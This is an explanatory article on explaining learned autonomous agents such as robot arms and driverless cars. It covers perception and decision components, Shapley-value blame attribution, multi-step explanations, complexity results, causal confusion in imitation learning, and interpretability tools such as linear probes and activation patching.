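# Explaining autonomous agents built from learned perception and learned decision making

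## The agent, its parts, and what explaining it means

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Examples include game-playing programs, robot arms and driverless cars. Many agents contain two learned parts: a perception component, which turns sensor input into an internal description of the scene, and a decision component, which turns that description into an action. Engineers choose a type of network, a training method and a body of data instead of writing rules for either part. Training then sets the numerical values inside the network, often billions of them. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik argues that such systems are opaque because developers do not choose these values, so they do not fully determine how the system solves its problem and may be unable to explain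 how it does so.

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable to people. According to Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), a review of 189 studies on explaining agents, the field goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, and its present name caught on after the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme under it in 2017. Most of the field's tools were developed for static models, such as a classifier that receives a photograph and returns a label. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues find those tools limited when each decision builds on earlier ones.

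### The policy and the loop around it

What counts as an observation or an action depends on the agent's body. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence whose observations are several camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Its actions are commands to the joints or to the gripper end of the arm. The model outputs short sequences of future commands, called chunks, and the robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the model computes a new one.

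The policy is the whole mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does. With p for the perception component and d for the decision component:

action = d(p(observation))

The inner term, p(observation), is the representation, meaning the numbers that one part passes to the other. These numbers may correspond to something a person would name, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead, or they may not. The formula is a simplification, because most robot policies also take a written instruction, many take the last few observations along with the current one, and some return probabilities over actions instead of a single action. In all these cases, one function still feeds its output to another.

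Then the agent acts, and its action changes what it will observe. If t counts the steps, a is the action, o the observation and s the actual state of the world, which the sensors capture only in part:

- aₜ = d(p(oₜ))
- sₜ₊₁ depends on sₜ and aₜ
- oₜ₊₁ depends on sₜ₊₁

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give two examples of how an agent's actions can change what it senses next. A reaching arm may hide the object from the camera, and a light push may reveal how the object responds to force. A classifier's answer to one photograph, by contrast, has no effect on which photograph comes next.

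The loop matters for explanation because it divides responsibility for behaviour. Bekkemoen writes the probability of a trajectory, meaning a whole run of states and actions, as a product that in slightly adapted notation looks like this (the bar reads "given"):

P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × policy(a₀ | s₀) × world(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × policy(a₁ | s₁) × world(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Half of the repeating factors describe the world, so a complete account of p and d would not be enough to determine what the robot will do over the next minute. That would also require an account of the kitchen.

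### How the parts learn

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. A reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, so training has to account for each action's later consequences as well as its immediate ones. The driverless-taxi company Waymo trains its driving model this way in a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

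Imitation learning starts from recordings of someone doing the task. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action, given the same observation and instruction. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier Physical Intelligence model, gives this as the typical recipe for robot models that take instructions. The objective has no term for success. A policy that learns from people putting cans in baskets is scored on how closely it matches their movements, and where the cans end up affects training only because the demonstrations mostly ended well. A known weakness is that once a learned driver strays from the expert's path, it meets situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors compound (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

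### Three ways of joining the parts

The older design for driverless cars is a chain of separately built modules. One detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, another forecasts where other road users will be some seconds ahead, and a planner picks a path. The modules exchange bounding boxes around objects and projected trajectories, which people can read. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), this design is easier to debug and lets engineers replace one module without changing the others. Its drawback, according to Guan and colleagues, is a brittle interface between modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and the planner may receive an abstraction that has lost information the cameras recorded.

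The alternative is to train one network from sensors to action. Early versions mapped road images directly to steering commands. The term "end-to-end" has since broadened, and Guan and colleagues apply it to systems with considerable internal structure, provided that the structure is trained for the final driving behaviour. Waymo's system is somewhere between the two designs. Its components exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning) and the training signal passes through all of them, but the system also produces readable objects and road-layout elements, which Waymo uses for safety checks while the car drives. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software warns of the risks in rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems, a view in which Waymo has a commercial interest. Producing a readable object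 list alongside the embeddings does not guarantee that the system used the list to choose the car's path.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot or vehicle movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained to relate pictures and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. In several current VLAs, a smaller network called the "action expert" generates the movements. π0.7, for example, has a vision-language backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million.

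The action expert gets its information through attention, the operation by which one part of such a network reads from another. The network cuts its inputs into tokens, such as image patches, pieces of words, and slots for future movements. For each token, attention computes a weight for every other token the design allows it to read, then mixes in their contents in proportion to those weights. A weight measures how much one token drew from another, but not what happened to that content afterwards. For example, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot model whose attention follows a moved object while the arm mostly goes to the object's old position.

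A VLA of this kind can be described only loosely as a perception component with a decision component attached. The expert in π0.7 reads all of the backbone's internal activations, not a short summary that an engineer could print out. Ai and colleagues stop the expert's training signal from flowing back into the backbone, but they still train the backbone itself to predict the robot's actions, coded as discrete tokens. The backbone may therefore do some of the deciding as well as the perceiving, so where to draw the line between p and d is partly the analyst's choice.

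Some VLAs put words in the middle. π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements from the observation and that text:

P(movements, subtask | observation, instruction) = P(movements | observation, subtask) × P(subtask | observation, instruction)

Driving systems have a similar split. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes single-model designs from dual systems, in which a vision-language model provides high-level reasoning or guidance and a specialised driving module does the fast low-level work.

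### What "why did it do that?" can ask for

When a car brakes hard on an empty road, the passenger and the engineer who reads the log the next morning may both ask why, but they probably want to know different things.

A local explanation identifies what in the observation, the representation or the instruction made the agent take a particular action. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across situations, such as a tendency to brake for shadows when the sun is low. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) formally defines the local task as finding a human-readable account of the agent's response in a given state, and the global task as finding one that holds independently of any specific state. It also separates explaining the policy from explaining the objectives behind it. People asking about objectives want to know what the agent was trying to achieve.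 An intentional explanation answers them in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, such as "the car braked to avoid a pedestrian". Philosophers disagree about whether artificial agents have such states, but people ask for these explanations regardless.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) sort explanations by form in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. A mechanistic explanation cites what came before (the car stopped because it ran out of fuel), and a teleological explanation cites a purpose. A counterfactual explanation cites a change that would have altered the outcome (if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped). The forms can overlap. For example, "Had the car not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is counterfactual but also conveys a purpose.

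Zednik adds that a system is opaque only relative to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that would explain its behaviour for their purposes. The framework borrows from the vision scientist David Marr and distinguishes questions about what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the machinery it happens. An operator mostly needs to know what the system does, that is, which inputs give which outputs. A developer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works, that is, which internal variables carry input to output.

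Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than everyday speech does, for questions about which regularity in the environment the system's behaviour tracks. These questions have little to do with purposes, and answering them means "looking out" at the surroundings in which the system learned and works. An old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones illustrates this. The network sorted the pictures correctly, but all the friendly tanks were in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, and it had learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. Neither a list of its inputs and outputs on those pictures nor a statement of its purpose would have revealed the problem.

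### Faithful, plausible, justified

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. An explanation can be one without being the other. A true account of an agent's four billion parameters would not satisfy a listener, but people may readily accept a false explanation that the agent was reacting to a pedestrian.

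Gyevnar and colleagues show how strongly people are drawn to plausible explanations. They asked 54 people to watch 14 short driving scenarios and explain one vehicle's behaviour in their own words, then had 382 others rate the explanations. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy the raters found an explanation was how much it seemed to cite a purpose, and participants referred to mental states as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver. Because the explainers had only watched the scenes, high ratings are evidence of what people like to hear and carry no information about how any car makes its decisions.

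Faithfulness needs a different test. Vouros calls one common standard fidelity. It requires a simpler, readable model that stands in for the agent to reproduce the agent's responses and identify the features that matter to them. Reproducing the responses is the easier requirement. On the sunny and cloudy pictures, a rule about tank shapes would always agree with the weather-tracking network but misreport what the network responds to. To find out which feature the network uses, someone has to intervene by changing one thing, such as the sky, while holding the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes.

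Justifying an action is different from explaining it. A justification gives reasons why the action was right, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. If a car brakes because of a shadow just as a child steps out from behind a van, the child's presence justifies the braking but doesn't explain it. The literature does not always make this distinction. Bekkemoen, for example, follows a definition that requires an explainable system to be able to justify its decisions. A system could meet that requirement by giving good reasons that had nothing to do with why it acted.

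### A soup can on the floor

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a VLA that had learned from demonstrations to put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor.

A local explanation has to begin by choosing one of the episode's many actions, such as the opening of the gripper. The representation may have placed the basket where it no longer was. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that disturbs robot tasks in controlled ways, interprets some similar failures as the model failing to locate an object after it moved. Or the representation may have located the basket correctly, but the decision component produced the practised motion anyway. The fault could also lie earlier, in a poor grip or a late command. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an imagined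 robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The event "records an outcome, not its cause", and separating the possible causes takes evidence from each component. In the notation above, the question is whether p(observation) changed when the basket moved and, if it did, whether d responded to the change.

A global explanation describes a general pattern, so it would need more episodes than this one. "The arm releases the can where the basket used to stand" and "the arm aims for the basket but misjudges small shifts" both fit the single drop, but they imply different results in most other cases. More episodes could show whether the can lands in the same place when the basket moves ten centimetres, when it moves to the right, or when there is no basket at all.

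A bystander would probably say the robot was trying to put the soup in the basket and missed. The instruction and every earlier success support that reading. But the instruction would justify picking up the can whether or not the words had any influence on the arm. Grant and colleagues ask whether such a policy follows its instruction and picks out the right object, or replays a movement tied to where things stood during training. If it replays a movement, "missed" may be the wrong word, because the can may have gone exactly where the policy was sending it.

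## Why explaining the parts does not explain the whole

Suppose an engineer has collected the usual explanations of the dropped soup can: a saliency map (which marks the pixels that most influenced the perception component), a table of attention weights, and a log of the commands sent to the gripper. Zhu and colleagues describe an observer who has to work out from such records why an agent failed. They accept that existing methods explain perception components well, but say that an agent's behaviour "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations".

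Complete knowledge of p, d and the surrounding world would still be enough to determine what the agent does. A more modest and more common approach is to explain p and d separately, perhaps along with each time step, and treat the collection as an explanation of the behaviour. This is doubtful for four reasons. The explanations may use units that can't be compared. Responsibility for a failure may not divide between the parts. Explanations of single steps may not add up over time. Combining simple models may make an explanation impractical to compute, even when it is clearly defined. There are objections to each of these reasons, and some are good.

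### Pixels, weights and logs

A saliency map scores pixels, attention weights apply to tokens, and a log records actions. Zhu and colleagues point out that these have no common scale, so an engineer cannot tell whether looking at the wrong pixels did more harm than sending the wrong command. The explanations also leave a gap between perception and decision making, because an explanation of the perception component stops at the representation, and an explanation of the decision component takes the representation as given.

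The objection is that the units become comparable once someone measures what each part does to the final result. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this for a system that writes captions for photographs. It is a chain of learned parts, although it is not an agent, since its captions have no effect on the next photograph. A detector lists words for things in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate sentences without access to the image, and a reranker picks the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one part, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers then judged the final caption. The results for 1,000 images were:

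| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Every part now has a score in the same unit. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker did. Correcting each part separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, which is close to the 29.1 gained by correcting all three together. Incomparable units are therefore a problem with particular explanation methods, and intervening on the parts can solve it.

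People can correct what passes between the parts only if they can read it, as Nushi and colleagues note. Workers can remove a wrong word from a list, but nobody can write out the correct version of the internal activations that the action expert in π0.7 receives from its backbone.

### A crash with no single culprit

Averages over 1,000 images also don't show what happens in a single one. For a photograph with no blender in it, the captioning system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the word's low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that the individual contributions to this error cannot be separated. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses the same caption and raises the question of which component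 a team with a limited budget should work on first.

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A car needs 18 metres to stop. Its perception component overstates the distance to obstacles by 3 metres, and its planner, the decision component, brakes when the reported distance falls to 20 metres. The obstacle is then actually 17 metres away, so the car hits it.

| Change | Braking starts at | Outcome |
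|---|---|---|
| None | 17 m | Hits, 1 m short |
| Correct perception | 20 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| Trigger at 22 m | 19 m | Stops with 1 m to spare |
| Both | 22 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |

The perception component's estimate of 20 metres might be explained by how large the obstacle looked, and the planner's braking by the estimate reaching its 20-metre trigger. Both explanations can be faithful, but neither explains the crash, which resulted from how the components' behaviour combined with the stopping distance. The estimate was 3 metres too long, so braking began 17 metres from the obstacle, and stopping took 18.

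The standard tool for dividing a joint result among contributors is the Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation. Let v(S) be the result when the parts in the set S are in their corrected form and the others are as built. With n parts in all, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. In words, correct the parts one after another, note how much the result improves when part i has its turn, and average over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the total improvement, a property called efficiency.

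Score a crash as 0 and a safe stop as 1. If the engineer corrects perception first, perception earns the whole improvement and the planner nothing. In the other order, the planner earns it all:

- φ(perception) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- φ(planner) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The value comes out as an even split. It is a fair division of credit for avoiding the crash, but it names no culprit.

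Crash-or-no-crash may be too crude a score. Measured in metres to spare, the four outcomes are −1, 2, 1 and 4, and the Shapley value gives perception a share of 3 and the planner a share of 2. These shares are just the sizes of the two corrections, 3 metres of perception error removed and 2 metres added to the planner's trigger. If the engineer had tried a trigger of 24 metres instead, the planner's share would have been 4, and the planner would have appeared to be the main cause of the crash.

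Another way to divide the blame comes from Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*. For a chain of two models they split the final error into three terms that do add up:

- what would remain even with the best possible second model, given the first
- what the second model adds because a model of its type cannot express that best solution
- what it adds because training did not find the best model of its type

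In the braking case the first term is zero. A constant error of 3 metres destroys no information, and a planner that braked at a reported 21 metres would have stopped in time. On this accounting the planner bears all the blame. A company whose specification requires reported distances to be true ones would put all of it on perception, because a 20-metre trigger is safe when the distances are right. Any of these rules can be reasonable, depending on what someone wants to do next. The choice between them comes from outside the two components, and no closer study of either one would settle it. (Investigators of real crashes face the same choice with far messier evidence.)

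A part's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the whole system performs, because correcting one part can make the system worse. In a variant of the example, perception understates distances by 3 metres and the planner brakes at a reported distance of 17 metres. The car therefore brakes at a true distance of 20 metres and stops in time. If someone corrects only the perception component, the car starts braking at 17 metres and crashes. Nushi and colleagues saw this happen with a captioning system and a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed a wrong word from the detector's list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to such a bear and produced a caption about a person instead.

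Retraining the second part does not always help. Wu and colleagues tested a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and feeds the estimates to detectors for cars and pedestrians. A new depth estimator had a lower test error than the old one (1.21 against 1.28). But when they retrained a car detector on its output, the detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new estimator was worse at long range and most cars in the data were far away. For pedestrians, the score of the same type of detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depths were better. When Wu and colleagues also restricted the detector's training to nearby pedestrians, the new estimator raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. So the loss came from how the parts fitted together, and even a faithful explanation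 of the depth estimator alone would have shown an improvement. These effects are modest beside the gain from perfect depth, which would raise the car score to 68.06, and improving a part usually does help.

### Whether the Shapley value is defined at all

Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Shapley method cannot meaningfully assign credit in pipelines where perception, planning and action depend strictly on one another. The Shapley formula needs a result for every subset of parts, and in such a pipeline, they argue, most subsets are either undefined or bound to fail. For example, it makes no sense to ask how well an agent performs without perception if everything downstream needs perceptual input.

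A subset of parts that is bound to fail can still be scored, and its score is zero. For example, if a car drives safely only when both parts are present, the scores are 0 with neither part, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, and the formula gives each part one half. Where a subset really is undefined, a part can be replaced instead of removed, as in the braking example, where a corrected version replaces a faulty one.

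In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the models that run the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of language-model agents. Each module runs on either a small default model or the model under test, which gives 16 combinations, all of which can attempt the tasks. Each module's share is relative to the default, so a stronger default would produce different shares.

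Removing components can still show how much each one contributes, even when the agent almost always fails without one of them. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) switched five components of a language-model agent on and off in all 32 combinations and computed exact Shapley values. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, agents without access to tools scored between 0.000 and 0.099, close to the certain failure that Zhu and colleagues describe. The Shapley value was +0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning, which on average made the agent worse. A formula that adds up one fixed effect per component accounted for 91.6% of the variation in Liu's data, although Zhu and colleagues hold that components multiply each other's effects. This is weak evidence about robots, since most of Liu's components are extra instructions to a single language model and none of them interprets camera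 images. It does show that the values exist and that complementarity should be measured in each system.

The better complaint is that the Shapley value can be well defined and still say little. In the working car, each part is necessary. In the crashed car, correcting either part is sufficient. These are opposite situations, and both yield one half each. What separates them is the interaction term,

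v(both) − v(perception only) − v(planner only) + v(neither)

which is +1 for the working car and −1 for the crashed one. Anyone who has the four outcomes can see this directly, and turning them into two shares throws it away.

Averaging hides context in the same way. In Liu's runs with a small model, adding a self-evaluation step to a tools-only agent lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the agent already had instructions for structured reasoning, adding the same step made almost no difference (0.215 against 0.220). With a much larger model, in a single run, the step raised the tools-only agent's score from 0.369 to 0.441. No single number could describe what self-evaluation contributes in general.

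### Steps that do not add up

The explanations so far have each concerned one decision, but agents make many, and Zhu and colleagues sketch how an error in one may affect later ones. A perception mistake at time t narrows the reasoning at t+2, which affects the choice of tool at t+4, and the failure becomes visible at t+7. Correctly explaining each action would not explain why the whole run failed.

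In the braking example, the car has its last chance to stop when the obstacle is 18 metres away. Perception reports 21 metres, which is above the planner's 20-metre braking threshold, so the car does not brake. This local explanation is complete and faithful, but it is the same as the explanation for a moment earlier, when waiting was harmless. It doesn't show that this is the last chance to stop, because stopping distance depends on the tyres and the road, which the explanation leaves out.

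Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) state the problem precisely in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. They start from what later work calls a sufficient reason, a set of input features that, when held at their actual values, guarantee the same output whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

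They then extend the idea to a run of k steps. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the states the agent passed through and a₁, …, aₖ its actions. A k-step explanation is a list of feature sets E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each step and some possibly empty, that meets this condition for all sequences of states x₁, …, xₖ:

if each xᵢ₊₁ can follow xᵢ after the agent's action there, and each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ, then the agent takes action aᵢ at every step i

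The first clause concerns the environment, which has a rule about which states can follow which. Bassan and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that has three binary inputs. The network chooses the same action for (1, 1, 1) at step one and (1, 0, 1) at step two. Taken alone, each step has a minimum explanation containing only the third input. Joining the two gives "the third input at step one and the third input at step two". But the third input never changes between steps in this environment, so fixing it at step one also fixes it at step two. The second half of the joined explanation is therefore redundant, and the whole is not even minimal, although each part was as small as possible.

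How much this matters in practice depends on how much carries over from one step to the next. Bassan and colleagues trained agents to move around a grid with obstacles, using eight input features and four possible moves, and explained 931 runs of up to 14 steps. Combining the minimum explanations for each step gave 35 features on average, compared with 7 from their best method for finding the true minimum across the whole run. That method solved nearly all the cases. In one eight-step run, five sensor values, four of them from the first step, were enough to determine the entire path.

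Joining the explanations of single steps gives a correct explanation. Bassan and colleagues say that every action follows if every step keeps the features in its own sufficient reason. But the joined explanation includes more than is needed, and it does not show which facts mattered once and then carried forward. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road, for example, its initial distance and speed may determine all the later readings. A list that cites the current distance at every step hides this.

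The definition also requires someone to supply a rule for which states can follow which. This is easy for a grid, but nobody has such a rule for a robot arm in a kitchen. Without one, the shorter explanation is unavailable.

### When simple models combine into hard ones

Even when every term is defined, finding the explanation may take too long. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study this problem for ensembles, groups of models that each receive the same input and vote on the answer. They count a type of model as interpretable if an algorithm can produce explanations for it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

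A single linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, does well by this standard. One can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by giving every other feature its least favourable value and seeing whether the answer stays the same. When two linear models vote, the same check is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The proof builds on the subset-sum problem, which is to find out whether some of a given list of numbers add up exactly to a target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least the target, and another can test whether it is at most the target. Each test is easy, but both pass only when the sum equals the target, and finding out whether that can happen is hard.

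The result for two linear models does not cover every kind of explanation. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is even harder, and the proof of this uses five linear models. Exact Shapley values are already hard to compute for one. By contrast, with a fixed number of decision trees, most of the explanations that Bassan and colleagues consider can still be computed in polynomial time.

The theorem concerns voting, so it does not establish that a chain of perception and decision must be harder to explain than its links. If one linear map feeds another, the result is also a linear map and is no harder to explain. The difficulty can return when the first part outputs only yes or no. For example, a perception component might have two linear detectors, one for obstacles and one for whether something is in the car's lane, and feed a planner that brakes only when both respond. Each detector is easy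 to explain and the planner's rule fits in a sentence, but the whole system combines two linear classifiers much as a vote does.

In these agents, though, both parts are usually neural networks, and Bassan and colleagues prove that no such gap exists for neural networks. Given several networks and a voting rule, one can quickly build a single network that computes the outcome of the vote. The same holds for a chain, since connecting the outputs of p to the inputs of d produces one network about as large as the two together. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think that explaining the whole agent belongs to a harder class of problem than explaining its parts, which is already in the hard class.

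Size still matters within that class. A planner may take a few dozen numbers as input while the perception component takes a million pixels, so a guaranteed explanation may be feasible for the planner alone but not for the whole agent. The grid agents had eight inputs. These are also worst-case results about exact explanations, so they don't rule out approximate methods. Nor do they show whether a person would understand the explanation.

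### Passing credit back through the chain

The main reply to the whole argument is an approximate method from *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021). The method explains the last model first, then passes the credit back through the earlier models to the original inputs. Here the Shapley value divides credit among input features instead of among components.

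The method compares the scene to be explained with a baseline scene. For a chain of two parts it works as follows:

1. Divide the change in the action between baseline and scene among the numbers in the representation. Call the credit of the j-th number cⱼ.
2. Divide the change in each of those numbers among the pixels. Call pixel i's share of the change in the j-th number φᵢⱼ.
3. Convert the shares into credit for the action: credit of pixel i = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ × cⱼ / (change in the j-th number).

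The division in step 3 solves the problem of units. Dividing a share in metres of reported distance by the total change in metres gives a fraction, and multiplying that fraction by cⱼ gives credit for braking. Because the shares φᵢⱼ of each number add up to its total change, the total credit stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that this holds for a series of any length if the method applied to each model has the efficiency property.

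One method explains a chain of models by passing attributions back from each model to the one before it. It was tested on mixed chains that methods for a single type of model cannot handle. In one, an image network passed features to a set of decision trees that recognised handwritten zeros. Blanking out the pixels with the highest attributions changed the output about as much as it did with the best of the slower general-purpose methods, and the computation was roughly ten times faster. In another, a simulated bank used a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. The bank could send each score's attribution back to the company that produced it, and the company could spread it over its own data without revealing its model. All the parties have to use the same baselines for this to work.

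The results are exact Shapley values if every model in the series is linear, and approximations otherwise. The approximation can be badly wrong in some cases. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, one visual cue lowers the reported distance by 5 metres and another raises it by 5. The reported distance stays the same, so neither cue gets any credit, although either one alone might have determined whether the car braked. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging and finding leads to investigate, and prefer exact methods or simpler models where the stakes are high.

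Applying the rule to the crashed car shows a different kind of limit. The scene is the moment of braking, when the true distance is 17 metres and the reported distance is 20. The baseline is an earlier moment, when the true distance is 37 metres and the reported distance is 40. The planner's output goes from 0 to 1 between the two, and the reported distance, its only input, gets all the credit for that change. If 15 of the 20 metres of difference come from how large the obstacle looks and 5 from how low it stands in the picture, passing the credit back gives 0.75 to size and 0.25 to height. A car with correct perception would report 17 and 37 metres and would also be braking in the scene. Its cues would get the same 0.75 and 0.25, because the constant 3-metre error cancels out when one reported distance is subtracted from the other.

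The credits explain why the car was braking at 17 metres when it had not been at 37, but not why it braked too late. A baseline at a true distance of 19 metres would distinguish the faulty car from the sound one, because only the sound car is already braking there. But an engineer would think to choose that baseline only if they already suspected what went wrong. The method also explains one pass through the chain at a time, so it does not address errors that carry over from one step to the next.

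### One network, no parts

People who build end-to-end driving systems may think much of this doesn't apply to them. If a single training process shaped the whole network, the network is one function from sensors to actions, and the analyst drew the boundary between perception and decision. Sufficient reasons and Shapley values can then explain steering directly in terms of pixels, without converting between the units of separate parts or dividing blame among them.

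The reply is right about blame. Joint training that penalises only collisions might leave the 3-metre overstatement in place and move the trigger to a reported 23 metres, and the car would stop safely every time. The internal number that looked like a distance would then be a code that the rest of the network uses correctly, so it would be wrong to call it an error. Wu and colleagues also expect that sending the training signal back through the chain would remove some of the self-defeating improvements they describe, but not where several downstream tasks need different things from the same upstream model.

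But treating the agent as one function hides differences that a developer needs to know about. Suppose one car has accurate perception and a trigger of 20 metres, and another has the 3-metre understatement and a trigger of 17. They brake at exactly the same moments, so any explanation based only on inputs and outputs is the same for both. Some theorists require a good attribution method to explain two such systems identically, an axiom they call implementation invariance. The method of Chen and colleagues does not always satisfy it. The difference between the cars doesn't affect a passenger, but if an engineer installs a better perception component, or uses the same distance reading to keep a gap from the car ahead, only the first car will still work correctly.

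Treating the agent as a single function does not remove the feedback loop in which its actions affect what it perceives next. The numbers inside a jointly trained network may not represent what their position in the design suggests, so experiments are needed to determine what they do represent and whether the agent's actions depend on it.

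## What trained agents see and what they act on

What a network represents and what its actions depend on are separate questions. Information is *encoded* if someone can read it out of the representation. It is *used* if changing it changes the action. Suppose a driving agent's representation has just two numbers, h₁ for the distance to the car ahead and h₂ for that car's colour, and the decision component computes

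braking = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂, with w₂ = 0

Anyone who records h₂ can tell the colour of every car, but changing h₂ never affects the braking, so the colour is encoded but not used. The zero is easy to see here. A real robot policy spreads information over thousands of numbers and many layers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it uses the information it encodes.

An agent may also use information that it would do better without, and imitation learning can encourage this.

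### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the first network can match the recordings closely by braking whenever the light is on. This fails on the road because the light stays off until the car brakes. The second network has to rely on what is in the road, and it drives well.

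The network treats the brake light as a cause of braking, but it is an effect. The recordings don't correct this mistake because what the driver saw and did a moment ago influences both the light and the driver's next action, so the two are correlated while the human drives. Once the network drives, the previous action is its own and the correlation no longer holds. Testing the network on new recordings does not reveal the problem, since a human was driving in those too.

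De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation. In Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The network with the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite earlier driving experiments in the game GTA V, where a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but collided about twice as often.

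Their remedy is an intervention in which they train one network to act with any subset of its input variables hidden, let it act with different subsets visible, and keep the visible subset that earns the highest rewards. If an expert is available, they can choose the subset without rewards by asking the expert what to do in a few disputed situations.

Later work found similar problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that receive past observations and learn to repeat their previous action. A driving policy that receives its own speed, for example, may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each of these problems has so far needed its own fix, and some researchers blame the change in situations once the policy takes control rather than confusion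 about causes. The same paper includes robot policies that ignore their instructions in this group. All of these policies rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but fails when conditions change. A robot may rely on the scene if it always came with the same task in training, or on the instruction if it always came with the same movement.

### Four tools

A *linear probe* tests whether a network encodes a piece of information. The researcher runs the network on many inputs with a known property, such as which object the instruction names, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a linear formula to predict the property from the activations and measures its accuracy on new inputs. In the braking example, a probe for colour would score 100%, which is why a probe alone can't show that the network uses the information.

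*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the steps:

1. Run the network on a clean input, such as an image with its correct instruction, and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, such as the same image with "left" changed to "right" in the instruction.
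3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations at one layer with the stored clean ones.
4. Subtract the score of the plain corrupted run from the score of the patched run. The score might be the error in the predicted movement.

A large difference means that the output depends on something the layer carries. Patching requires a separate run for each layer, so many researchers use an approximation that multiplies the change in activations by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in them. This covers all the layers with two forward runs and one backward calculation. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the approximation's results correlated with those of real patching at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, but at only 0.089 for π0.5. The approximation may therefore be unreliable on one VLA even if it works well on another.

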